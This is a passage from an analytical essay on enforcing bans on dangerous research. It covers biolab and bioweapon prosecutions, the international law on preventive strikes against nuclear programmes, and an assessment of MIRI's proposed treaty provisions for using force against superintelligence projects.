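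Prosecutors charged Zhu over his company's test kits. The company had imported faulty kits from China and sold more than a million of them for nearly $4 million, claiming they were made in America and authorised by the FDA. A grand jury indicted him on three counts in November 2023. An August 2024 indictment raised the number to twelve (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, *Conspiracy and Fraud Charges Added Against Operator of Central California Bio-Lab*). A jury convicted him on all twelve in May 2026. Each fraud count carries up to 20 years in prison. None of the charges concerned the pathogens, as Reedley's city manager, Nicole Zieba, complained in ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026).

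The judge had not sentenced Zhu by early December 2026. His lawyers asked for a new trial, and the court scheduled that motion for 16 November and sentencing for 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). On 9 November, almost four years after Harper saw the hose, state officials arrived to clear out the last of the test kits (KMJ, *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today*, 2026).

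By then police had found more of Zhu's materials in a Las Vegas house linked to him, which they searched at the end of January 2026 after someone who had been in the garage reported falling "deathly ill". The FBI collected 1,266 samples and tested 15, according to SNCTC's *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a presentation by southern Nevada's counterterrorism centre. KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* reported that most of the items were components for medical test kits, and that the germs included old, unengineered influenza samples. The FBI saw no sign of a continuing threat to the public.

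From the evidence, the Las Vegas house seems more likely to have been used for storage than as a working laboratory, although Howell writes that Zhu apparently kept the laboratory running from custody. SNCTC says the items reached the house in late 2023, after a plan to open a laboratory in the city failed, and the FBI found that many had badly degraded. Zhu's lawyer denied that he was involved in any laboratory there, according to TribLive. Prosecutors charged the property manager, Ori Solomon, with illegally possessing guns, then in May 2026 asked the court to drop the case "in the interests of justice", as NBC News Las Vegas' *Feds drop case against man arrested in Las Vegas biolab investigation* (2026) reported.

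Even if the house was only used for storage, the materials stayed there for more than two years while Zhu was in jail and under federal investigation. One of the lessons SNCTC lists is that clear authority to regulate or investigate such laboratories is lacking. Fresno's city council began work on an ordinance to make laboratories more visible, and members of Congress proposed bills to find illegal laboratories and train local police to recognise them. Nobody knows how many other unregistered laboratories exist, so nobody can tell whether the prosecution has deterred anyone else.

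### Aum Shinrikyo

Japanese police had far more warning about Aum Shinrikyo, a religious group that recruited chemists, doctors and engineers. The group came to believe that it had to survive or hasten an apocalyptic war. In November 1989 its members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer preparing a case against the group, along with his wife and baby son. One of the killers dropped an Aum badge in the family's flat, but police treated the case as a disappearance for almost six years.

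The group began trying to make botulinum toxin in 1990, and in the summer of 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo building. Neighbours complained about the smell. Officials could not get inside, but they took a sample of the liquid running down an outside wall. Years later, scientists found that the sample contained a strain of anthrax used in animal vaccines, which was practically harmless to people.

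Aum had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994 it released the gas in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police focused their investigation on Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man who had called for help when his wife collapsed. Soon afterwards, people living near Aum's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of fumes. By November a police laboratory had found traces of sarin in the soil there, and on 1 January 1995 a national newspaper reported the finding. Aum then began to dismantle its sarin plant.

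Police planned to raid the group on 22 March 1995. Its leaders learned that a raid was coming and, partly to disrupt it, released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March. The attack killed at least 13 people and injured thousands. About 2,500 officers then carried out the raids, more than four months after the soil test.

The police already had the power to investigate murder and kidnapping, but they were slow to use it against a legally recognised religion. Each prefecture had its own police force, and no single force had all the information. Making sarin was not in itself a crime in Japan until parliament banned it that April. Parliament later gave the police more power to work across prefectures, and in 1999 it allowed the state to monitor groups that had committed mass murder. The state has monitored Aum's successors since then.

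For years Aum's leaders had good reason to think that the police would not act, so r in the owner's choice was low. When r suddenly rose, they did not stop, because they had already committed murders that carried the death penalty and could expect no leniency for giving up. Facing a threat with no believable promise of restraint, they had a reason to attack first, and the police left them enough time to do it.

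### He Jiankui

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited human embryos to try to make the resulting children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in 2018. The journalist Antonio Regalado found the experiment in a public registry of clinical trials and revealed it on 25 November that year. Several American scientists had already known of his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none alerted the Chinese authorities or the public. They would have had no obvious place to report a foreign colleague.

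Within days, Chinese officials suspended his work and opened an investigation. But they had no law made for the offence. Health ministry rules from 2003 forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court instead convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine without a licence, a charge normally used against fake doctors. The court also found that they had forged ethics documents. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

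China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. Other scientists seem to have held back. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for pregnancy, but then said he would wait for official approval, which Russia's health ministry said would be premature. No other scientist had announced the birth of a gene-edited baby by the time He Jiankui left prison in April 2022. This restraint is hard to attribute to his sentence, because scientists around the world had condemned the experiment and its results showed that the editing was unreliable. It may also be temporary, since by 2025 American start-ups were openly planning research on editing embryos.

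### Smuggling cases in 2025

In 2025, American prosecutors charged several foreign researchers with smuggling biological materials. Border officers had found most of the evidence by searching luggage, parcels and phones.

| Researcher | Material | Charges | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kseniia Petrova, Harvard Medical School | frog embryo samples, found at Boston airport in February 2025 | smuggling, concealment and a false statement | four months in detention before release on bail |
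| Chengxuan Han, a doctoral student from Wuhan | roundworm-related material, posted to a University of Michigan laboratory | smuggling and false statements | no-contest plea; three months already served; deportation |
| Yunqing Jian, University of Michigan | a crop fungus, found in her boyfriend's luggage at Detroit airport in July 2024 | smuggling and false statements | guilty plea; five months already served; deportation |

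The authorities had clear legal powers, since importing such materials can require a permit, lying to federal officers is a crime, and smuggling carries up to 20 years in prison. Officers stopped Petrova and Han on the spot, but prosecutors took eleven months to charge Jian.

The danger was much less clear. Jian's fungus, *Fusarium graminearum*, damages wheat and can make grain poisonous, and prosecutors called it a potential weapon for agricultural terrorism. But the fungus is already common on American farms and is not a select agent, and prosecutors did not charge her with terrorism. They asked for two years in prison, and the judge sentenced her to time served. A federal judge hearing Petrova's immigration case found that her samples were not hazardous.

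If Nagin's finding applies to scientists, these cases should discourage them from carrying undeclared samples, even though the sentences were short. Detention and deportation may have frightened foreign researchers more than the sentences did. The publicity could also discourage researchers from coming to the United States or from admitting a paperwork mistake to a border officer.

### The plague researcher who called for help

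Thomas Butler's case is the best-known warning that prosecution can discourage scientists from reporting lost pathogens. In January 2003 Butler, a plague expert at Texas Tech University, told the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Dozens of FBI agents arrived within a day. After long questioning he signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, and agents arrested him for lying about the loss. He later withdrew the statement, saying the agents had misled him into signing it. Nobody has established what happened to the vials.

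Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences, many of which concerned drug company payments he had not shared with his university rather than the vials. In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of lying about the vials and of most other charges involving plague, but convicted him on 47 counts. Three were for sending plague samples to Tanzania without the right permit and labels, and the other 44 were about money. He was sentenced to two years in prison and lost his career.

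The leaders of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warned the attorney general that the case could discourage other scientists from working on dangerous germs. Four Nobel laureates publicly defended Butler. Prosecutors could answer that he had broken shipping rules and that a jury had found him guilty of fraud. But Butler's troubles began when he reported a loss, which may have made other scientists less willing to report lost vials.

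The next case looked like a plain mistake. In 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, called an ambulance for his dying wife, and the crew noticed laboratory equipment that he used in his art. The FBI investigated him for bioterrorism, although his bacteria were harmless. Prosecutors then charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008.

Evidence that such cases reduced reporting is mostly anecdotal, since unreported accidents are not counted. Some laboratories destroyed their collections instead of registering them. In 2010, Dias and colleagues compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. They found that scientists had not abandoned this research, but that each published paper cost two to five times as much. The increase is better evidence that the rules were burdensome than that scientists feared prosecution.

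Even a modest fall in reporting would matter. Suppose, for illustration, that scientists report 80% of their accidents and inspectors discover a tenth of the rest, so regulators learn of 82%. If a harsh prosecution cuts reporting to 50%, regulators learn of only 55%. To get back to 82%, inspectors would have to discover 64% of the unreported accidents instead of 10%. Severe punishment can therefore lower the chance of detection, which has better evidence as a deterrent than severity does.

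American aviation regulators have dealt with this problem by usually waiving the penalty when a pilot reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days, as long as it involved no crime or accident. Scientists would have to trust a similar policy for laboratories, and it would need limits, or people could report deliberate misconduct to escape punishment. It might have protected Butler over the missing vials, but not over the payments from drug companies.

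## Does international law allow force against research?

International law gives a government very little authority to bomb a laboratory in another country. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations, forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state. The Charter makes two exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lets other states help if the victim asks. The Security Council can also authorise force under Chapter VII.

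The ban also covers threats. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said that a threat of force is unlawful whenever the force itself would be. A state that has no right to bomb a reactor therefore can't lawfully threaten to, so many past military threats against nuclear programs were probably illegal, whether or not anyone believed them.

### Attacks that have not happened yet

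Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force before it is attacked. Mary Ellen O'Connell, quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, says it may do so only with the Security Council's permission. The United States and many other governments accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen.

The usual test for whether a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked comes from the *Caroline* case. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test and argued that it had met it. Lawyers now take the test to require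 that the attack be imminent, meaning about to come, and that force be necessary, meaning nothing peaceful would stop the attack. The response must also be proportionate.

Research rarely comes close to being an imminent threat. Iraq and Syria were still years from a usable weapon when Israel bombed Osirak and Al Kibar, so there was time to deliberate and try other means. Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that the attacks most likely to delay a programme are also the hardest to justify.

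### The last chance to act

The argument for a wider reading starts from that mismatch. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), a memorandum by its legal adviser on the 2026 war, argues that self-defence cannot sensibly require waiting until a hostile state has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the last effective chance to stop the attack may come before the weapon exists. On this view, imminence should depend on how destructive the weapon is, how its owner has behaved and whether another chance to stop the attack is likely, as well as how soon the attack might come. Secrecy strengthens the argument, because a victim may get no warning.

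In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), the law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen argue that the Charter leaves dangers that are serious but not yet imminent to the Security Council. If the Council cannot act, a state whose enemy has promised for decades to destroy it can only wait. They suspect that some governments are reviving a nineteenth-century "right of self-preservation", and they worry that any state could abuse it.

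Davit Khachatryan raises that worry much more forcefully in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. He writes that the logic "has no limiting principle", since it applies to any state that a powerful neighbour thinks might become dangerous. Egypt could have used it to justify attacking Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and the Soviet Union to justify attacking China in 1969. Two rivals could each claim the right to strike first because the other might attack.

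Defenders can reply that the attacker must also show hostile intent, and Iran's leaders have hardly hidden theirs toward Israel. But the attacker is the one who judges intent, often from intelligence that nobody else can check. In the first section, the enforcer that feared a very large harm was willing to act at 14% confidence. Requiring imminence is a crude safeguard against acting on such low confidence, but it makes the attacker wait for better evidence.

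It is also hard to tell whether an opportunity to attack is the last. Israel told the Security Council in June 2025 that it had acted in the "last window of opportunity", and it attacked again eight months later. The first attack may have created the second opportunity by setting Iran back. But in that case, any programme that survives a bombing can later present another last opportunity to attack it.

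### How governments reacted

On 19 June 1981 all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)* (1981), which "strongly condemns" Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor as a "clear violation" of the Charter. Israel also lost its technical aid from the IAEA, according to Israel National News. But the resolution imposed no sanctions, and its supporters had different reasons for voting for it. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* quotes an American view that the capacity "to injure or even to destroy another State" does not justify force. But the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, told the Council that her government objected only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left room for a raid after diplomacy had failed.

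After Israel's 2007 strike on Syria, the Security Council held no debate, and hardly any government besides Syria and North Korea complained. Israel had not admitted the attack, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject, and their silence does not show that they consented.

Israel's legal justification for attacking Iran in June 2025 was that it faced imminent attack in a conflict already under way, and the United States said it was defending Israel. At the Security Council's emergency meeting on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes. Algeria, China, Pakistan, Russia and others doubted or denied that they were legal. Britain, quoted in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), said the United States had acted "to alleviate that threat" but did not say whether the strikes were legal. That September, Iran and five other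 states withdrew a draft IAEA resolution condemning the attacks. L'Orient Today's *Iran withdraws draft resolution to ban attacks on nuclear facilities* reported that Iran's ambassador said American intimidation had scared off supporters.

The reactions to the war of 2026 were more divided, as Shany and Cohen describe them.

| Position on the American and Israeli attack | Governments and organisations |
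|---|---|
| Supported it | Canada, Australia, Ukraine, Albania |
| Supported its aims without judging its legality | Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand |
| Said it broke the rules but was justified | Belgium |
| Rejected or criticised its legality | Spain, Italy, France |
| Condemned it outright | China, Russia |
| Condemned both the attack and Iran's response | African Union |

On 11 March the Security Council voted 13–0, with China and Russia abstaining, to condemn Iran's attacks on its neighbours. Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) criticises the resolution for not mentioning the bombing of Iran. A Russian draft that urged all parties to stop fighting, without naming any, failed the same day with four votes in favour, two against and nine abstentions (Mishra, 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks;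 Russia bid fails*).

The lack of a resolution against the United States means little, because the United States could have vetoed one. The failure of the Russian draft means more, since it got only four of the nine votes it needed. But some members may have objected mainly to its sponsor. Latvia said it could not support a text from a state that was breaking the same principles every day.

### Is the rule changing?

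Customary law changes when states claim a new right and others accept the claim as law. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice said that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule but appeals to the rule's own exceptions. By that standard the ban on attacking research has survived, because the State Department's memorandum does not rest on a right to stop dangerous programmes. The memorandum, which "does not rely on a theory of imminence", argues that the United States, Israel and Iran were already at war, since Iran had attacked Israel directly in 2024 and the ceasefire of June 2025 was only a pause. It adds that a state in a continuing conflict need not justify each new round of fighting.

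Just Security's reply to the memorandum is more convincing. An armed conflict determines which rules soldiers must follow, but it doesn't settle who had the right to attack. Russia and Ukraine were already in a conflict when Russia invaded in 2022, and that did not make the invasion legal. Trump had also announced the "Official END" of the 2025 war. Even if the theory were right, it would not allow a state to bomb the laboratories of a country it had never fought. A state could use it mainly against old enemies, and Fuhrmann and Kreps found that these are also the countries whose programmes governments are most likely to attack.

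Political leaders seem less attached to the rule than their lawyers. German chancellor Friedrich Merz said that classifying the attack under international law would have "relatively little effect". Shany and Cohen compare such reactions to the response to NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia, which many governments considered illegal but legitimate. CISAC's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply to Shany and Cohen, argues that the 2026 attack was a war of aggression.

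The rule looks much as it did in 1981, but breaking it now has milder consequences, at least for the United States and its friends. The rule could still change. Canada and Australia backed the United States for acting to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and if governments began to describe such action as a legal right, lawyers would have to take that seriously.

### What the law does provide

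Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can act against any "threat to the peace", even without an armed attack, so it can lawfully order a state to stop research years before a weapon exists. It ordered Iraq to disarm in 1991. In 2006 it told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, then imposed sanctions when Iran refused. But it has never authorised force solely to end a weapons programme. The United States and Britain argued in 2003 that Iraq's failure to disarm had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation to use force to drive it out of Kuwait, but most governments disagreed.

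Resolution 1540 requires every state to ban non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to enforce that ban. The UN Security Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, less than three months after A. Q. Khan's confession. States must also account for and guard related materials and control their export. Japan had no law against making sarin when Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and a gap like that would now breach the resolution. But this duty does not cover a state's own weapons programme, and the Council committee that reviews states' reports cannot punish anyone. The resolution also does not permit one state to attack another for failing to comply.

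A separate body of law limits what an attacker may hit once fighting has begun. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, protects nuclear power stations from attacks that could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses, even if the station is a military target. A station can lose this protection if its electricity regularly, significantly and directly supports military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

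The rule covers only nuclear stations that generate electricity, which would include Bushehr but not the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow or a research reactor like Osirak. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. The International Commission of Jurists' *Iran/United States* (2025) refers to a broader "prohibition of attacks on nuclear facilities", and non-binding resolutions of the IAEA's general conference support one. In 1988, a few years after India had planned its raid on Kahuta, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, including enrichment plants and research reactors. They exchange lists of these installations every January.

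### Whether a legal threat is easier to believe

Targets have taken illegal threats seriously. Iraq built a duplicate enrichment plant even after the Security Council had unanimously condemned Israel. The condemnation also did not stop Israel from bombing Syria 26 years later. Legality probably affects credibility mostly by changing what other countries will do. In 1991 the United States fought Iraq with the Council's permission, from bases in Saudi Arabia and with more than thirty partners. In 2003 it had no new permission, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from Turkish soil, partly because the war seemed to lack international legitimacy. Most Turks also opposed the war for other reasons.

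In the first section's example, the enforcer acts if it is at least 71% confident of the danger. If authorisation cut the cost of acting, C, from 100 to 60, the enforcer would act at 43%, so its target would have more reason to worry. If acting alone raised C to 150, the enforcer would hold back even if it were certain of the danger. But a public debate over authorisation also gives the target time to hide things. If that lowered the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.4, the threshold with authorisation would be 75%, slightly above the original 71%.

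The Council also cannot authorise force against its five permanent members or, usually, the states they protect. In spring 2026 Bahrain proposed a resolution allowing "all necessary means", the UN's usual phrase for military force, to keep the Strait of Hormuz open. Russia, China and France objected, and Bahrain limited it to defensive means, according to PBS's *Russia and China veto watered down UN resolution*, but Russia and China still vetoed it. China's ambassador said that the Council must not lend "a veneer of legitimacy" to unauthorised operations (United Nations, *UN / Strait of Hormuz Veto*), which suggests that he thought the Council's backing could make them look more legitimate.

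Vetoes also weaken peaceful pressure. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23–3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. A similar report in 2006 led to sanctions, but the Arms Control Association expects no action this time because Russia and China oppose it (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Eight days after the vote, both countries vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring the existing sanctions. China's envoy blamed the American exit from the 2015 deal and the two rounds of strikes during negotiations (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). China might have protected Iran anyway, but the strikes gave it a reason it could defend publicly.

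The 2015 deal with Iran included a way around the veto. A participant that accused Iran of a serious breach could start a 30-day period, after which the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions on their own. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure, and the sanctions came back in September 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Iran, Russia and China had known for ten years that this could happen. But Russia calls the return of the sanctions illegal, and without an expert panel the Council has lost its main independent source of evidence on who is breaking them.

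The veto also limits what the Council can promise a state that complies. Sanctions with no end date stay in place until the Council votes to lift them, so one permanent member can block their removal, as the United States was prepared to do with Iraq in the 1990s. The Council cannot guarantee a state's safety from a permanent member either. Even if Iran met every demand in the Council's resolutions, the United States could still bomb it and veto a resolution condemning the attack.

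## How do advocates of an AI ban use these precedents?

A government that wanted to stop AI research in another country could not count on the Security Council's permission. The best-known proposal for a worldwide ban does not require that permission. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, and has worried for about twenty years that AI far smarter than people would kill everyone.

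In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, a March 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky called on governments to agree to shut down all large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, and to track every sale of the specialised chips that run them. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of these chips, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed members should make clear that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

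Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that if China or the United States bombed a data centre in the other country, the attack would start a war, "full stop". Yudkowsky replied that he had never proposed using nuclear weapons. He meant that governments should be ready to destroy a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened a nuclear response.

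Yudkowsky also distinguished lawful state force from private violence. He returned to this distinction in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He argued that attacking one person or company would achieve nothing because others would buy the chips and carry on. In his view, only a rule that applied everywhere could work, and people should be able to predict and avoid the force behind it, as they can with tax law. Shapira, who debated the *TIME* article in 2026, similarly argues that a strictly enforced treaty involves no violence unless someone chooses to break it.

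That defence is easier to accept for a country that signed the treaty than for one that never did. Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only their members, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to announce that it would strike outsiders. He cited Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor as a precedent. One reader thought Israel had been right to bomb the reactor, but objected that the raid was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it. The reader added that governments had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without signing a treaty to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor.

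The objection is correct, since Israel acted alone and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Yudkowsky also thinks that without the raid Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait, which is doubtful given how little plutonium Osirak could have made. The raid is good evidence that a frightened government will bomb a country that has agreed to nothing, but not that other governments would agree in advance to such an attack.

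Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that ASI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, so a single project anywhere would endanger every country. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, they want nuclear powers to watch AI research closely and make clear that they would attack any country pursuing it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, compares one ASI built outside the treaty to "a mass thermonuclear exchange".

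### What Article XII would allow

In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, restrict some research and put large groups of AI chips under inspection. The rules on force are in Article XII, "Protective Actions".

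Any member state could use force under this article, alone and without a prior vote, against another member, a country outside the agreement or a private group. The attacking state would need "credible evidence" that the target was working towards ASI in breach of the agreement, or was about to. Scher and colleagues do not define credible evidence, but under Article II, members would assume that anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission was trying to build ASI.

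The upper limit for a training run is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. An attacker would only have to show that a run exceeded the limit and would not have to prove the project's purpose, which governments have disputed for more than twenty years in the case of Iran's centrifuges. Mistakes about purpose would matter less, but states would be more likely to bomb projects that were never going to produce ASI. Scher and colleagues accept that risk because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and better methods can produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

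Force is supposed to be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A separate dispute procedure gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. But a state could skip the earlier steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". The first UN sanctions on Iran came nine years before the 2015 deal, but a large training run usually takes weeks or months, so an attacker could call almost any case time-sensitive.

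The attacker could then sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize its chips, or bomb its hardware and buildings. It would have to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical", and could not use the attack to take territory or resources or to change the target's government. At the start, or as soon as security allowed, it would have to publish a statement that:

- explained the protective purpose of the attack;
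- identified the activities and facilities under attack;
- set the conditions for stopping, and promised to stop once the target met them.

The other members would agree not to retaliate. The attack would have to end when the coalition certified that the banned work had stopped, when the target verifiably gave up or destroyed its chips, or when the attacker decided that the threat was over. The agreement's Executive Council would then review whether the attack had been necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If not, the council could call for sanctions on the attacker or make it give up AI hardware.

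The published conditions are a serious attempt at assurance. Neither Iran in 2026 nor Iraq in the 1990s could be sure what would end its punishment. A target under Article XII would at least know what the attacker wanted, but it would still need the attacker, or a coalition led by the United States and China, to agree that it had complied.

Scher and colleagues justify the attacks by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. They call the attacks "pre-emptive", although most would be preventive, since the danger would come from an AI that did not exist yet. Members of the agreement could not make unlawful force lawful by consenting to it, because the Charter overrides other treaties under Article 103. A country outside the agreement would not have consented to its terms.

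### Why make the threat in advance?

Treaties often leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues spell theirs out because they consider deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", and because a written rule can limit how states use force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky supports explicit threats by citing a view that Hitler read Britain's politely worded warnings over Poland in 1939 as conciliatory. He says Saddam Hussein may have made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait.

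His own example is North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks diplomats should tell it plainly that the data centre will be destroyed with conventional weapons unless it shuts the site down. If North Korea refused, he thinks the United States and China should carry out the strike. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons.

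A clearly worded threat reduces the risk of a misunderstanding, but it does not show that a government would attack. It also gives the target time to hide or defend its project, which was Robert Johnson's objection to threatening China in 1964.

Article XV extends the threat to countries that leave the agreement. A departing state would have to give a year's notice and spend that year handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked afterwards if it worked towards ASI. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody, inside or outside the agreement, can be allowed to build ASI, and that one departure could lead others to leave and join a race. They acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

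North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and Article XV is meant to prevent that kind of exit. But some governments may refuse to join an agreement they can leave only by giving up most of their AI industry. Staying out would not make them safe either, because Article XII also covers outsiders, and they could not buy the coalition's chips.

### The precedents checked

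Scher and colleagues cite several cases in which states acted against technology they considered dangerous. Some show that governments were willing to act, but few show that the work stopped.

| Precedent | Were governments willing to act? | Did the work stop? |
|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions on Iran, from 2006 | yes, including Russia and China | no; Iran accepted temporary limits in 2015 |
| Stuxnet, around 2010 | yes, but in secret | no; a delay of uncertain length |
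| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | yes, openly | enrichment apparently did, but the fate of the uranium is unknown |
| UNSCOM inspections in Iraq, 1991–98 | yes, after Iraq had lost a war | yes, together with sanctions |
| Operation Desert Fox, 1998 | yes, for four days | the main programmes had already ended |
| UN sanctions on North Korea, from 2006 | yes, but without force | no |

The sanctions on Iran are the best precedent for rival powers acting together, because Russia and China voted for every round between 2006 and 2010. Iran still expanded its programme for years before it accepted limits. Scher and colleagues cite the 2015 deal but do not mention that the United States later left it while Iran was complying. A government deciding whether to trust the promises in Article XII would probably take that withdrawal into account.

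Stuxnet was secret sabotage, so it is an awkward model for an agreement that requires a public statement. The June 2025 strikes were open, but they left inspectors unable to monitor Iran's enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues wrote before the 2026 war, which began with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader. Such attacks are hard to reconcile with a rule limiting force to the dangerous work itself.

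Scher and colleagues present UNSCOM and Desert Fox as a response to Iraq's nuclear violations, but the IAEA was responsible for the nuclear side, and Iraq's nuclear programme had ended in 1991. UNSCOM is still the strongest success on their list, though it worked in a country that had just lost a war. Desert Fox is a poor precedent because the weapons programmes it targeted had mostly ended and Iraq shut the inspectors out afterwards.

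North Korea is the precedent for acting against a country that has left a treaty. After its first nuclear test, the Security Council imposed sanctions under Article 41 of the Charter, which covers only measures short of force. The case therefore does not support bombing a country that withdraws. Scher and colleagues admit that the sanctions did not stop North Korea, so it is odd that another article by MIRI's governance team calls North Korea and Iran "good historical examples" of how to deal with such countries.

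MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for explicitly legal military action. But under Chapter VII the Security Council decides collectively, while under Article XII of MIRI's proposed agreement each member would decide for itself and face a review only afterwards.

### Could such a threat deter anyone?

These cases make it believable that a coalition would act, but they give much less reason to think it would end a determined country's programme. The threat could still deter an owner if carrying it out would do enough other harm (L in the first section's model), but Article XII deliberately keeps that harm small by ruling out regime change and wider war aims.

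The more an owner values its programme, the larger the loss needed to deter it. With the model's figures for a strong threat and a fully trusted promise (d = 0.8, r = 0.9, s = 0.7, *a* = 0), an owner stops only if the loss it faces, L, is more than about 69% of the programme's value, B. If B is 100, a loss of 70 is enough, but if the owner expects ASI to bring it enormous wealth and power and puts B at 1,000, the loss has to be about 690. An owner who fears that ASI would kill everyone has no reason to build it and needs no threat. Article XII is therefore aimed at governments that think the danger is exaggerated, and they are the hardest to deter with a narrow strike.

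MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) accepts part of this. It expects that some powerful actors will want ASI too much to be deterred, and concludes that the coalition must make it impossible to build ASI by unsafe methods. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that deterrence is at the core of the agreement. It also means the coalition would often have to carry out its threats successfully, which is what the precedents give least reason to expect.

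### Would fear unite the great powers?

China and Russia have repeatedly protected Iran at the Security Council. Advocates answer that an Iranian bomb would threaten Israel far more than China, whereas ASI would threaten China and the United States equally. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons despite hating each other, because neither expected to do well out of a nuclear war.

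MIRI prefers to compare a ban on ASI to wartime alliances rather than to nuclear nonproliferation, because nonproliferation mostly aimed to keep nuclear weapons from additional countries, while a ban would also bind the great powers. Its examples include the alliances of Athens and Sparta against Persia and of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union against Germany. Chinese Nationalists and Communists also suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI argues that leaders would likewise put their rivalries aside if they came to see ASI as at least as dangerous as the Nazis.

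The argument is reasonable, though limited. In the enforcer's condition from the first section, q·s·V > C, V is very large for every great power if the research endangers everyone. No past research programme threatened all the great powers in this way, so their disagreements over Iran do not refute the argument.

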